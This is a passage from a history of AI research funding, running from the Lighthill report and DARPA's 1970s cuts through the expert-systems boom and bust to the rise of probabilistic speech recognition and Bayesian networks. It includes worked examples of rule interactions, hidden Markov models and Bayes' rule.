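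Michie made the same point by comparing a laboratory robot to a wind tunnel, which engineers use to test ideas. The bridge between aircraft design and the study of bird flight is aerodynamics, the theory that applies to both, rather than the building of wind tunnels. Michie hoped for a similar theory of intelligence but admitted that it was still "at a primitive stage". He also complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading Americans for their opinions. Lighthill's acknowledgements listed McCarthy and Minsky only because he had read their work.

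The analogy is a good defence of the aim, but the research council also had to judge progress, on which the defenders were less united. McCarthy called AI "only moderately successful" and complained that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Sutherland, who wanted more money for basic AI, thought that much British work was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories. Michie rejected this. Needham and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh himself, largely agreed with Lighthill, although Longuet-Higgins had some sympathy for Sutherland's idea of basic research.

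Lighthill was a severe judge, however. McCarthy later recalled that in their debate at the Royal Institution in London, which the BBC filmed, he pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an expert on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. McCarthy noted that other specialists carried on and made considerable advances. If Lighthill judged AI, then only about 25 years old, by the same standard, he was using one that few young sciences would have met.

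### The council's steer, and what happened at Edinburgh

The council presented Lighthill's survey as an independent outsider's view. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows from Lighthill's papers that the council had given him a preliminary steer. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer "quite a strong" one and mentions the council's worries about costs. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned the survey specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's money.

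Agar traces the attack on the middle category to a principle Lighthill held throughout his career, that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. On this view, Lighthill probably needed little steering, and the council influenced the outcome mainly by choosing him. The council had also received contrary advice from a panel of computer professionals, which recommended giving machine intelligence special encouragement, so it could have found support for whichever decision it preferred.

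Lighthill's categories were partly Michie's. In a mid-1960s report for the same council, Michie had drawn the field as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other, and a bridge with a question mark on it between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map of the field, directly or indirectly, from Michie, the person it harmed most.

Edinburgh University kept working on AI but reorganised the work. In a 1982 letter, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped it to flourish "while Michie moved to the sidelines". Michie accepted early retirement that year. Lighthill had an obvious interest in this version, but other people at Edinburgh had also been unhappy with the old arrangement. James Fleck, whose study Agar quotes, found that departments with heavy teaching loads resented a group that had so much talent and publicity and did so little teaching.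 Also in 1982, Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI and recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the centre had survived but was short of money.

The introduction to the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major national effort did not come until September 1982. If any country had an AI winter in the 1970s, it was Britain. But Britain was a small part of the field. Michie estimated that the American effort was at least twenty times as large.

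### DARPA and the robots

American researchers followed the British dispute closely. In May and June 1973 Flowers received letters from Charles Rosen, whose group at SRI had built Shakey, and from Nils Nilsson and ten other scientists in the United States. The National Research Council reports that the Lighthill survey also led the Department of Defense to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme.

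The panel included some of the main figures in AI, but it raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. It informed George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA who was then a senior defence research official and later became director of DARPA. DARPA moved money out of robotics and into research with a defined military mission. This hurt SRI, which had committed heavily to robots, even though its group had done lasting work on planning and machine vision. DARPA also let its speech programme end in 1976 without the follow-on that Roberts had intended.

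It is doubtful how much of this Lighthill caused. Fleck believed that the British survey did much to sharpen the focus of American AI research, but Saul Amarel, an AI researcher who later headed DARPA's computing office, said that "it didn't affect this country". The dates partly support Amarel. Rosen remembered ARPA funding the robot for six or seven years. If that funding began around 1966, when SRI's AI centre took shape, it ended in 1972 or 1973, before any American panel could have read the published survey and reacted to it. Roberts's formal programme and the demand for military relevance also predated the survey by several years. Lighthill probably gave another argument to officials who already wanted more practical results.

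### Counting the researchers

If the 1970s were a winter, the number of people in AI should have fallen or at least stopped growing. Haigh tested this with the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so AI was growing faster than computing as a whole during the years that, as Haigh notes, are conventionally considered the darkest of the first winter.

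Haigh also searched Google's collection of scanned books for the phrase "artificial intelligence". Its use grew steadily through the 1970s, and the only pause came in the mid-1960s, which most histories describe as a golden age. The main international AI conference had nearly 1,000 registrants in 1977.

Each of these measures has a weakness. Joining an interest group is easy, and many members were probably students or programmers who never held an AI grant. Books mention a subject when it is in trouble as well as when it is doing well. The figures also cover the United States far better than Britain, so they can't rule out a British winter. They do show that the field kept attracting people, which is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. The National Research Council's statement that the three leading laboratories kept most of their money is also evidence against a collapse, but the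 council gives no yearly totals for the 1970s that would show whether one happened.

Haigh argues that the legend arose because the researchers hurt most by the cuts and the new reporting rules also wrote the history. They worked at a handful of famous laboratories, gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Meanwhile AI was spreading to many universities that had never had a large ARPA contract and so had little to lose.

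### Who lost

The clearest losers were the American machine translation groups, SRI's roboticists and Michie. They had little in common except that each depended on one or two sponsors. The machine translation groups lost funding because their systems compared poorly with human translators, which their defenders largely accepted. Michie lost support partly because some colleagues shared the doubts about his field, and partly because of university politics and a review that had been steered. SRI's robot group had real results, but on a topic DARPA no longer wanted.

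These cuts did not help another tradition replace symbolic AI, because nearly all the work that lost money was symbolic. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon continued their symbolic research and remained well funded. Neural networks had lost most of their American funding before 1970, and nobody moved the money saved on robots to them. Lighthill was more favorable to them than the American establishment. He thought theories of neural networks had a real place in brain research, provided that the theorists learned some biology. But he placed them in the life sciences, so their prospects depended on psychologists and biologists rather than on the committees that funded AI.

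The pressure did change research within symbolic AI. Lighthill's favourite example of success was DENDRAL, a Stanford program that used a large store of detailed chemical knowledge to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He reported that researchers in automation were themselves concluding that general methods failed and that detailed knowledge of one narrow area succeeded. Sponsors, who wanted useful products, favoured the same kind of program that researchers were finding successful.

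## The expert systems boom and its collapse, 1980 to 1993

DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill admired, became the model for a new kind of product, the expert system, which applies rules collected from human specialists in one narrow field. Its co-creator Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had studied under Herbert Simon, shared the view of Lighthill's automation researchers that detailed knowledge mattered more than general methods. His group later built MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections and kept its medical rules separate from the part of the program that applied them. This let the group remove the rules and use the remaining "shell", called EMYCIN, for other subjects. Expert systems brought symbolic AI new sponsors and much larger budgets, but the industry that sold them lasted only about ten years.

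### Three rules and a new disk drive

An expert system has two parts, a set of rules and an inference engine. Each rule takes the form "if these things are true, do this". The inference engine is a general program that compares each rule's conditions with the known facts, applies a rule whose conditions hold, adds the result to the facts and repeats the process.

A "knowledge engineer" interviews a specialist about how to do the job, drafts rules from the answers and runs them on test cases. When the system makes a mistake, the engineer traces the chain of rules that led to it and asks the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

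Suppose a computer manufacturer uses three rules to check its orders:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller card to run it, add a controller card.
2. If the order has a controller card and the cabinet has no free slot for it, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order has a second cabinet and only one power supply, add a power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive for a computer with a full cabinet and one power supply. At first only rule 1 applies. After the engine adds the card, rule 2 applies, and then rule 3. The engine stops when no more rules apply. If the customer asks why the bill includes a second power supply, the system can list the three steps that led to it.

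Now the company starts selling a drive with a built-in controller, which plugs straight into a slot. Rule 1 adds a card that the new drive doesn't need, so a maintainer restricts the rule to older drives. After that change, when a customer orders the new drive for a full cabinet, no rule applies, and the customer receives a drive with nowhere to put it. Rule 2 checks only for cards, which was enough when every drive needed one. The maintainer has to work out that rule 2 is the problem and then change it too.

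Any two rules might interact like this, so the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of rules. Three rules make 3 pairs, 750 make about 281,000, and 6,200 make about 19 million. Most pairs never affect each other, so nobody has to check them all.

XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, checked and completed orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), whose customers often chose parts that did not work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it after many attempts to automate the job had failed. Stephen Polit, a DEC employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that the system arrived in 1980 with about 750 rules, although Haigh gives 480 for the first release. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves.

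*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. XCON still worked satisfactorily but was getting harder to change, so DEC was rewriting it in a new language. XCON's builders had tried to limit interactions between rules. For example, one rule, translated into near-English in a University of Auckland text, first checks which step of the configuration process the program has reached, so that it can't apply at any other step.

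By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. The company said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Even at $150,000 a person, which is probably too high, the staff would have cost less than $9 million, so on DEC's own figures the systems easily paid for themselves. But DEC sold many complicated machines and already had close ties to AI laboratories. It also ran a training programme with fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship, which few companies hoping to copy XCON could have afforded.

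### Fear of Japan

In 1982 the Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason with stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. He had a financial interest as co-founder of three companies in the field, but he was also the leading expert on the technology, and politicians listened to him.

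Britain set up the Alvey programme, its first large national effort since the Lighthill report, and called the AI part "intelligent knowledge-based systems". European governments created a joint research programme called ESPRIT. In the United States, companies formed a research consortium with government backing, and in 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, which was to spend $1 billion over ten years.

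Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to improve computing in general and see which uses emerged. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Congress would pay for that, so he built the proposal around three military systems, according to the Good Science Project, a group that studies research funding. Pilot's Associate would advise air force pilots, a battle management system would help the navy plan operations, and an autonomous land vehicle would scout for the army. About 60 percent of the money was for industry, and most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

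The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research for the first five years, in millions of dollars. The Strategic Computing column is the Council's total including the programme minus its total excluding it.

| Year | Strategic Computing | Other federal AI research | Total | Applied research, share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 49.0 | 56.6 | 105.6 | 58% |
| 1985 | 63.0 | 94.1 | 157.1 | 60% |
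| 1986 | 116 | 136 | 252 | 68% |
| 1987 | 92 | 165 | 257 | 67% |
| 1988 | 115 | 159 | 274 | 69% |

Spending rose about two and a half times in four years. XCON and MYCIN had given sponsors some reason for optimism, but neither had improved by that much since 1983. Much of the increase came from an exaggerated fear of Japanese competition. *ARPA and SCI*, a long review, quotes extensively from Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of Strategic Computing, which concludes that the Fifth Generation project helped Japan's computer industry but did not put it ahead of America's.

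### The warning of 1984

At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale University introduced a panel on what might go wrong in the field. AI Magazine printed the discussion as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). McDermott described a worst case in which, five years later, the autonomous vehicles did not work, the Japanese government had abandoned the Fifth Generation, every start-up had failed, and funding for the whole field had disappeared. "Everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else," he said. He said some people already called this condition the "AI Winter", and the panel is the term's best-known early source.

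Drew McDermott did not think even a milder version was likely. John McDermott, who built XCON, was also on the panel and doubted that disappointed customers would stop paying for research. Ronald Ohlander of DARPA predicted failures and a shake-out among companies, but thought government funding would probably increase.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book or two, and he expected the companies' presidents to blame AI for the poor results and complain to senior defence officials. He also said someone at DARPA had told him the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. If so, the extra money could not fund much more research in the short run, and it raised salaries for anyone willing to leave a university and build products.

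### How the boom ended

The companies that made Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, were among the first to fail. Two of the companies had come out of MIT. The machines sold well while expert systems were fashionable, but ordinary workstations, especially those of Sun Microsystems, improved quickly, and software companies wrote expert-system shells for cheaper computers. The market for Lisp machines collapsed in the late 1980s.

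This was a failure of one kind of hardware, and it is weak evidence about symbolic AI. Cheaper computers should have helped expert systems by lowering their price. DARPA, like the investors, had backed LISP hardware, and in 1983 it approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to put a LISP processor on a single chip.

The three military projects had very different results. The navy's was the most successful. Its developers installed a test system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor, where officers tried it on real data and told the developers what to fix. By 1987 the system could do some planning tasks in 90 minutes that had previously taken 15 hours.

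Pilot's Associate combined five expert systems. In a March 1988 demonstration it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and revised a mission plan, but it needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. Its builders reasonably expected faster computers to close that gap. A harder problem was that the five systems had different objectives and sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, much as individual rules can conflict. The developers partly fixed this, but the system still could not recognise some manoeuvres, and it never went into service.

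The autonomous land vehicle, which the army had never requested, depended mainly on computer vision. In May 1985 it followed a road for about 1,000 metres at walking pace, and it passed later tests at up to 20 kilometres an hour. But shadows, low sun and dirt on the road interfered with its vision, and the contractor, Martin Marietta, spent months preparing for each demonstration. One obstacle-avoidance program worked on the test roads but not in a parking lot. In late 1987 a panel of officials and researchers reviewed the project, and Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon called it "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988.

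These projects relied on a plan to make expert systems much larger. Existing ones had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. Strategic Computing aimed for 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. MYCIN's 475 rules had taken 20 person-years, and at that rate 30,000 rules would take about 1,260 person-years. DARPA therefore paid two companies, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop general tools for writing rules much faster. The tools did not speed up the work, and after four years DARPA was preparing to end both contracts. Computers became as fast as DARPA had hoped, but nobody knew how to write and manage enough rules to use that speed.

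DARPA's next plan moved "machine intelligence" under the heading of software, and the agency turned to high-performance computing for problems such as weather prediction. Budget cuts under President Reagan contributed to this shift. The agency kept its speech recognition research, where probabilistic methods were doing well, and started a programme on neural networks. DARPA's budget for basic information science, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

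Drew McDermott's worst case came only partly true. Many start-ups failed, but some did well, and federal money for AI was still growing in 1988, when the Lisp machine companies were already in trouble. Haigh nevertheless calls the period the real AI winter and says it lasted about two decades. References to AI in books fell by more than two thirds from their peak, and no AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Grosz (2005) recalled in *Whither AI* that the AAAI still feared a winter in 1993–95. The slump was not worldwide, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

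### Expert systems and databases

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and came to market at about the same time. Both started as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, and both had impressive prototypes, Turing Awards for their inventors, and start-ups with close ties to universities. Relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most successful companies. The market for expert-system software shrank because most buyers could not develop the skills to use it. Companies that had bought it to replace scarce experts had to hire other scarce experts to maintain it.

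The contrast between expert systems and databases is good evidence that merit mattered, because expert systems attracted at least as much enthusiasm and the customers were spending their own money. Comparing two products can't rule out other causes, such as IBM's role in developing the relational database. But one likely reason for the difference is that a database company can sell the same software to a bank and an airline, and clerks keep the data up to date as part of their ordinary work. An expert system needs new rules for each customer, and someone must revise them whenever the business changes.

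Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, surveyed by telephone the owners of commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most of the systems had fallen into disuse, while about a third were thriving. Most of the failed systems had met their technical and economic goals. Gill attributed the failures to management problems, such as users who did not accept the system, developers who left, and trouble moving from development to maintenance.

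However, a technology that stops working when its developers leave has a technical weakness, even if managers experience it as a staffing problem. John McCarthy had criticised expert systems as "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make them obsolete. During the boom, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), of Xerox's research centre, made the related criticism in *Expert Systems* that these programs often contained no statement of where their knowledge stopped. Even so, Gill's figures show that expert systems were more useful than their reputation in the 1990s suggested. A third of the products survived for five years, which is respectable for a first generation, and the disappointment came partly from forecasts of a $4 billion market that turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

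Strategic Computing also had one very large practical success, the planning program DART, which helped organise American logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report that DART saved the Defense Department more than all of Strategic Computing had cost. DARPA's director at the time, Victor Reis, said it had repaid 30 years of spending on AI. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the savings may have been large mostly because wars are expensive. Still, DART justified a lot of spending that had looked wasted in 1988.

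### Cyc and the case for more time

Cyc is a rare test of the defense that an unsuccessful tradition needed more time, because it went on long after the boom ended. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), the American consortium formed in response to Japan. He thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense, and he set out to write it down by hand. Lenat's (1995) examples include the facts that people must be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table.

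Accounts of Cyc's cost differ widely. Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, but these look like figures for the whole consortium, which employed about 400 people. The abstract of Lenat's *CYC* (1995) put the work since 1984 at one person-century, or about ten people working for ten years. If that work had cost $500 million, each person-year would have cost $5 million. Yuxi Liu's critical history, *Cyc* (2025), gives $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades, or a plausible $100,000 per person-year.

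Lenat had estimated that about 2,000 person-years of work would give Cyc enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. By Liu's figures, the project has now had that much work and contains about 30 million rules, but it has not reached that point. In 2016 the company that took over Cyc told MIT Technology Review that it was still adding knowledge by interviewing experts. Liu blames the company's secrecy for part of the failure, and a more open project might have done better. But Cyc had long-term funding and far better computers than anyone had in 1984, so it is hard to blame the funding cuts of the late 1980s for the failure of hand-written knowledge.

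### New names

Drew McDermott's prediction about names was one of his most accurate. Some users began calling their programs "knowledge-based systems" because "expert" promised too much, and DARPA's contractors used the term "domain-specific software". According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, programmers now call the expert-system shell a "rules engine". Trilogy, a successful software company with a founder who had learned about XCON, sold programs that did similar work for other manufacturers.

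The National Research Council cites an estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use by the late 1990s. Companies had also built many smaller ones into other software. The council says AI's methods of organising knowledge strongly influenced object-oriented programming, now a standard way of writing software. Haigh says only that the two developed in parallel.

A new name helped a project keep its funding, but it also hid where the work had come from. A manager who bought a rules engine in 1998 might not have known that it was AI, and so would not have counted it as a success for symbolic research. Counts of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books fall when people rename their work as well as when they abandon it, so they probably overstate how much symbolic AI shrank after 1988.

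## How probabilistic methods won, 1971 to 2000

DARPA kept paying for speech recognition after it had lost patience with expert systems. By then the best speech programs relied on probabilities that computers had estimated from recordings and text, and made little use of specialists' rules about language. Probabilistic methods took over speech recognition because programs that used them won contests DARPA organised. They also took over much of the research on machine reasoning, which had no such contests.

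### Choosing the likeliest words

A speech recognizer receives a recording and must find the words that produced it. Call a possible sequence of words W. The program needs the W with the highest probability given the sound, or P(W | sound). Nobody can estimate this directly, because no two recordings are exactly alike, but Bayes' rule turns the problem around:

P(W | sound) = P(sound | W) × P(W) / P(sound)

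P(sound) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the W with the largest P(sound | W) × P(W). P(sound | W) measures how well the words fit the recording, and P(W) measures how likely someone is to say those words, regardless of the recording.

Suppose a noisy recording could be "the ship sailed" or "the chip sailed", and the sound fits "chip" three times better. The program estimates P(W) by counting how often one word follows another in a large body of text. It gives pairs that never occur a very small probability instead of zero. (Both sentences start with "the", so its probability makes no difference.)

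| Candidate | Fit to the sound | Chance of the noun after "the" | Chance of "sailed" after the noun | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the ship sailed" | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.000000008 |
| "the chip sailed" | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.000000000012 |

The program chooses "ship", which is about 670 times likelier. A golf commentator might say the sentence with "chip", and the program would get it right if the sound were more than 2,000 times likelier for "chip" than for "ship". A hand-written rule that chips do not sail would have excluded that sentence whatever the sound.

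Programs usually used a hidden Markov model to measure how well words fit the sound. The model treats a word as a chain of states, roughly one for each basic sound. The program cuts the recording into slices of about a hundredth of a second. In each slice, the model is in one state and produces one sound reading, whose probability depends on the state. It then stays in that state or moves to the next. The states are called "hidden" because the program has access only to the readings.

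A simple model of the word "she" has two states, "sh" and "ee", and two possible readings, "hiss" and "hum". The model produces a hiss with probability 0.9 in "sh" and 0.2 in "ee". After each slice in "sh", it stays there with probability 0.6 or moves to "ee" with probability 0.4. Once in "ee", it stays there. The recording is hiss, hiss, hum.

If the word must start in "sh" and end in "ee", the model can produce this recording in two ways. It can spend two slices in "sh" and one in "ee", with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.16. Or it can spend one slice in "sh" and two in "ee", with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 0.06. The sum, about 0.21, measures how well "she" fits the sound. A drawn-out "sh" causes little trouble because the model can stay in that state longer.

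The program learns these probabilities from recordings whose words are known. It starts with rough guesses, works out which paths through the states would best explain the recordings, re-estimates the probabilities from those paths, and repeats until the estimates settle. More recordings give better estimates, whereas an expert system improved only as fast as people could write rules for it.

The program never learns what a ship is, which put the method at odds with most AI research on language. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the computational linguist Yorick Wilks, who observed in 1977 that almost all AI language programs shared a "strong emphasis on the role of knowledge".

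### The programme that met its targets and lost its money

Lawrence Roberts started ARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of John Pierce's committee, and it mostly funded knowledge-based approaches. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J.C.R. Licklider, reduced the goal to 1,000 words from a limited number of speakers in a quiet room, on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years, a total equal to what ARPA's whole computing office had received in 1965, and planned a second five-year project. Most of the money went to five groups, including Raj Reddy's at Carnegie Mellon University.

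Reddy's group first built Hearsay-I, which had separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning. The modules proposed and tested guesses about the sentence and shared them through a common store called a "blackboard". James and Janet Baker, two graduate students, had moved to Carnegie Mellon because their own university lacked speech experts and adequate computers. Their program, Dragon, used a Markov model instead, and the group demonstrated it in 1974. Dragon's network of states could be built to admit only grammatical sentences, so a later writer quoted by the National Research Council exaggerated in calling the program "nothing but numbers".

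Both programs performed poorly by later standards. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Hearsay-I got 69 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks and Dragon 51 percent, but Dragon ran five to ten times slower. The group's next system, Harpy, combined features of both. It kept Dragon's single network of allowed sentences but dropped the probabilities of moving between states, and it followed only the most promising paths through the network, which made it fast.

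The targets for 1976 were a vocabulary of 1,000 words, errors of meaning in fewer than 10 percent of sentences, and a limit of about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Harpy handled 1,011 words, made errors of meaning in 5 percent of sentences, and used roughly a tenth of the permitted instructions. Reddy called the programme one of the few in AI to fulfil a five-year prediction on time and within budget.

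At least some DARPA managers disagreed. Nobody had fully worked out how to test the systems when the programme began, and researchers argued about whether the tests of Harpy had been fair. This was hard to settle afterwards, partly because the targets left the grammar to the researchers, and a 1,000-word vocabulary is much easier to handle if the grammar allows only a few of the words at each point. SRI and its partner never had their joint system tested.

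DARPA cancelled the second project. Licklider later said that the programme had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it". Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research usually doubted that more money would have rescued a project, but he thought so well of this one that he persuaded DARPA's Robert Kahn to pay for a study of what it had achieved.

The cancellation is a fairly clear case of a funder dropping work that had produced results. It is less clear that dropping Harpy itself was a mistake, since Reddy conceded that the design would not extend easily to vocabularies above 10,000 words, the size Roberts had originally wanted. But the programme had also produced Dragon, and DARPA now had no speech project in which to develop it.

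### IBM and the Bakers

IBM developed the idea instead. Around 1960 the company had decided not to support AI broadly, but in the 1970s it was losing business to makers of smaller computers and saw speech recognition as a new use for its large ones. Frederick Jelinek, who joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist, led the work. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, IBM did not think of it as AI.

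The group needed a great deal of English text to estimate which words follow which, but little text was computer-readable in the 1970s. Its main training material became 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself against antitrust cases.

The Bakers joined IBM in 1975, after finishing their doctorates. They built a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. In 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech from a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. A demonstration of either system would have impressed few sponsors. IBM could be patient because it expected computers to get faster and wanted to sell them.

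The Bakers wanted to sell simpler products at once, so in 1979 they left IBM for a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon. Exxon quit the speech business less than three years later, and the Bakers founded their own company, Dragon Systems. They supported it with custom work, government contracts and programs that recognized one word at a time.

The theory also came from outside AI. The National Research Council credits hidden Markov models to L. E. Baum and J. A. Eagon, who worked in the 1960s at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that serves the Pentagon. Probabilistic speech recognition therefore had support from IBM and a defence institute, and a base in engineering and statistics, so it did not need AI's sponsors. Neural networks had lost most of their support by 1970, and no company of IBM's size backed them.

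### Contests with a common score

In 1984, DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition as part of Strategic Computing. Many of the same laboratories took part, but this time the agency and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history that draws on 45 interviews, credits the design to Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager. His colleague Charles Wayne, who had just come from the National Security Agency, organised the first contest in 1987.

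Each group's program had the same task of transcribing new recordings, and was scored on the share of words it got right. The groups had to share their methods. The National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, helped DARPA run the tests each year. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, researchers had begun comparing programs on shared data in the late 1950s, but the practice was dormant in the 1970s, before DARPA revived it with funding attached.

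The common score addressed Pierce's old complaint that speech researchers never produced "simple, clear, sure knowledge". It also protected the programme inside the government, because managers could chart its progress. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Wayne with restarting the funding and write that American sponsors would not have paid for any other kind of programme at the time.

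Two systems competed in 1987. Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon entered a program of hand-written rules, although Dragon had come out of the same group 13 years earlier. Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company, entered a hidden Markov model and won narrowly, to general surprise. Five more teams joined in 1988, and the hidden Markov model decisively beat the hand-written rules. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", mainly because computers and data had been too limited to train them.

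Koch and Peterson conclude that the contests showed statistical methods to be more effective than rules. Their interviewees included the officials who introduced the contests and scientists from the winning company, so their account probably favours the winners. The contests themselves also favoured statistical methods. DARPA paid for large sets of recordings with correct transcripts and gave them to every team. A hidden Markov model can use these directly to improve its probabilities, but they are much less useful to a group that writes rules. The scoring also took no account of meaning or of which words mattered most.

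Still, IBM's researchers had concluded years earlier, with the company's own money and without DARPA's requirements, that statistical methods transcribed speech better than hand-written rules. A company that hoped to sell transcription had no reason to prefer statistics if rules worked better. DARPA's test was also close to what users wanted, since a person dictating a letter cares mostly about whether the words come out right. DARPA influenced the result by choosing the task and supplying the data, but hand-written rules would probably have lost any realistic test of transcription in the late 1980s.

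### Who changed their minds

Over the next few years the method spread from speech to written language. By about 1992 statistical parsing, in which a program learns from examples how to work out a sentence's grammar, was displacing hand-written grammars. Mitch Marcus of the University of Pennsylvania led the creation of the Penn Treebank, a large set of text for statistical parsing that appeared in 1993.

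The publications of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language processing, show who moved. Between 1989 and 1994, many researchers who published there worked on tasks the government had set, such as answering spoken questions about airline flights and filling in forms with facts from news reports and military messages. Only those who entered the form-filling contest could attend its conferences.

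During those years the share of authors who kept publishing from one three-year period to the next rose sharply. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first published there in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. After the contests ended, 16 of them never published there again. The other nine stayed, mostly by moving towards work on language processing. Authors who had worked on the government's tasks also moved into probabilistic methods, which grew throughout the next decade.

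These figures support both sides of the argument over whether funding drove the change. The 16 who left had evidently come for the contests and the funding around them, and much of the change came from newcomers rather than from linguists who had changed their minds. But the statistical methods kept spreading after the contests stopped, which suggests that money was not all that sustained them. Groups without DARPA contracts, such as AT&T and Cambridge University, had also entered the speech tests.

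In July 1997 the Bakers' company released Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which took dictation at normal speaking speed with a 23,000-word vocabulary on an ordinary personal computer. IBM released its own product in August, and the two companies together sold more than 75,000 copies by the end of the year. NaturallySpeaking, the leading speech product of the 1990s, descended from a student project in the programme that DARPA had stopped funding in 1976.

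### Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, brought probability into the study of reasoning. He was already known within symbolic AI for his work on heuristic search, one of the field's central topics. By the mid-1980s he was working on uncertainty, which expert systems had handled badly. Because specialists are often unsure of their conclusions, some systems attached a measure of confidence to each one, but their designers had more or less made up the rules for calculating it.

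Pearl's solution was the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something that may or may not be true and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Each node has a small table of probabilities that depend only on its direct causes.

A network might have two nodes, "pump has failed" and "alarm is ringing", with an arrow from the pump to the alarm. An engineer supplies three numbers. The pump has failed on 2 percent of days, the alarm rings on 95 percent of those days, and it rings falsely on 5 percent of the others.

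The network can calculate probabilities along the arrow, from pump to alarm, or against it. The alarm should ring on 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 of all days, or 6.8 percent. If the alarm is ringing, the probability that the pump has failed is 0.019 / 0.068, or about 28 percent. An expert system would need separate rules for the two directions, and an engineer who knows that the alarm catches 95 percent of failures might easily write "if the alarm rings, the pump has failed" with 95 percent confidence.

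The reduction is much greater in large networks. To describe 20 yes-or-no facts without assuming anything about their causes, an engineer would need a probability for every combination, or 1,048,575 independent numbers. If each fact has at most two direct causes, its table needs at most four numbers, so 80 are enough for the whole network, provided someone has drawn the arrows between causes and effects correctly.

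Pearl published the main account, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, in 1988. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, recalled that prominent researchers in both symbolic AI and neural networks accepted probability within only a few years. Russell and Peter Norvig emphasized it in their 1995 textbook, which soon replaced older symbolic textbooks as the standard at universities around the world.

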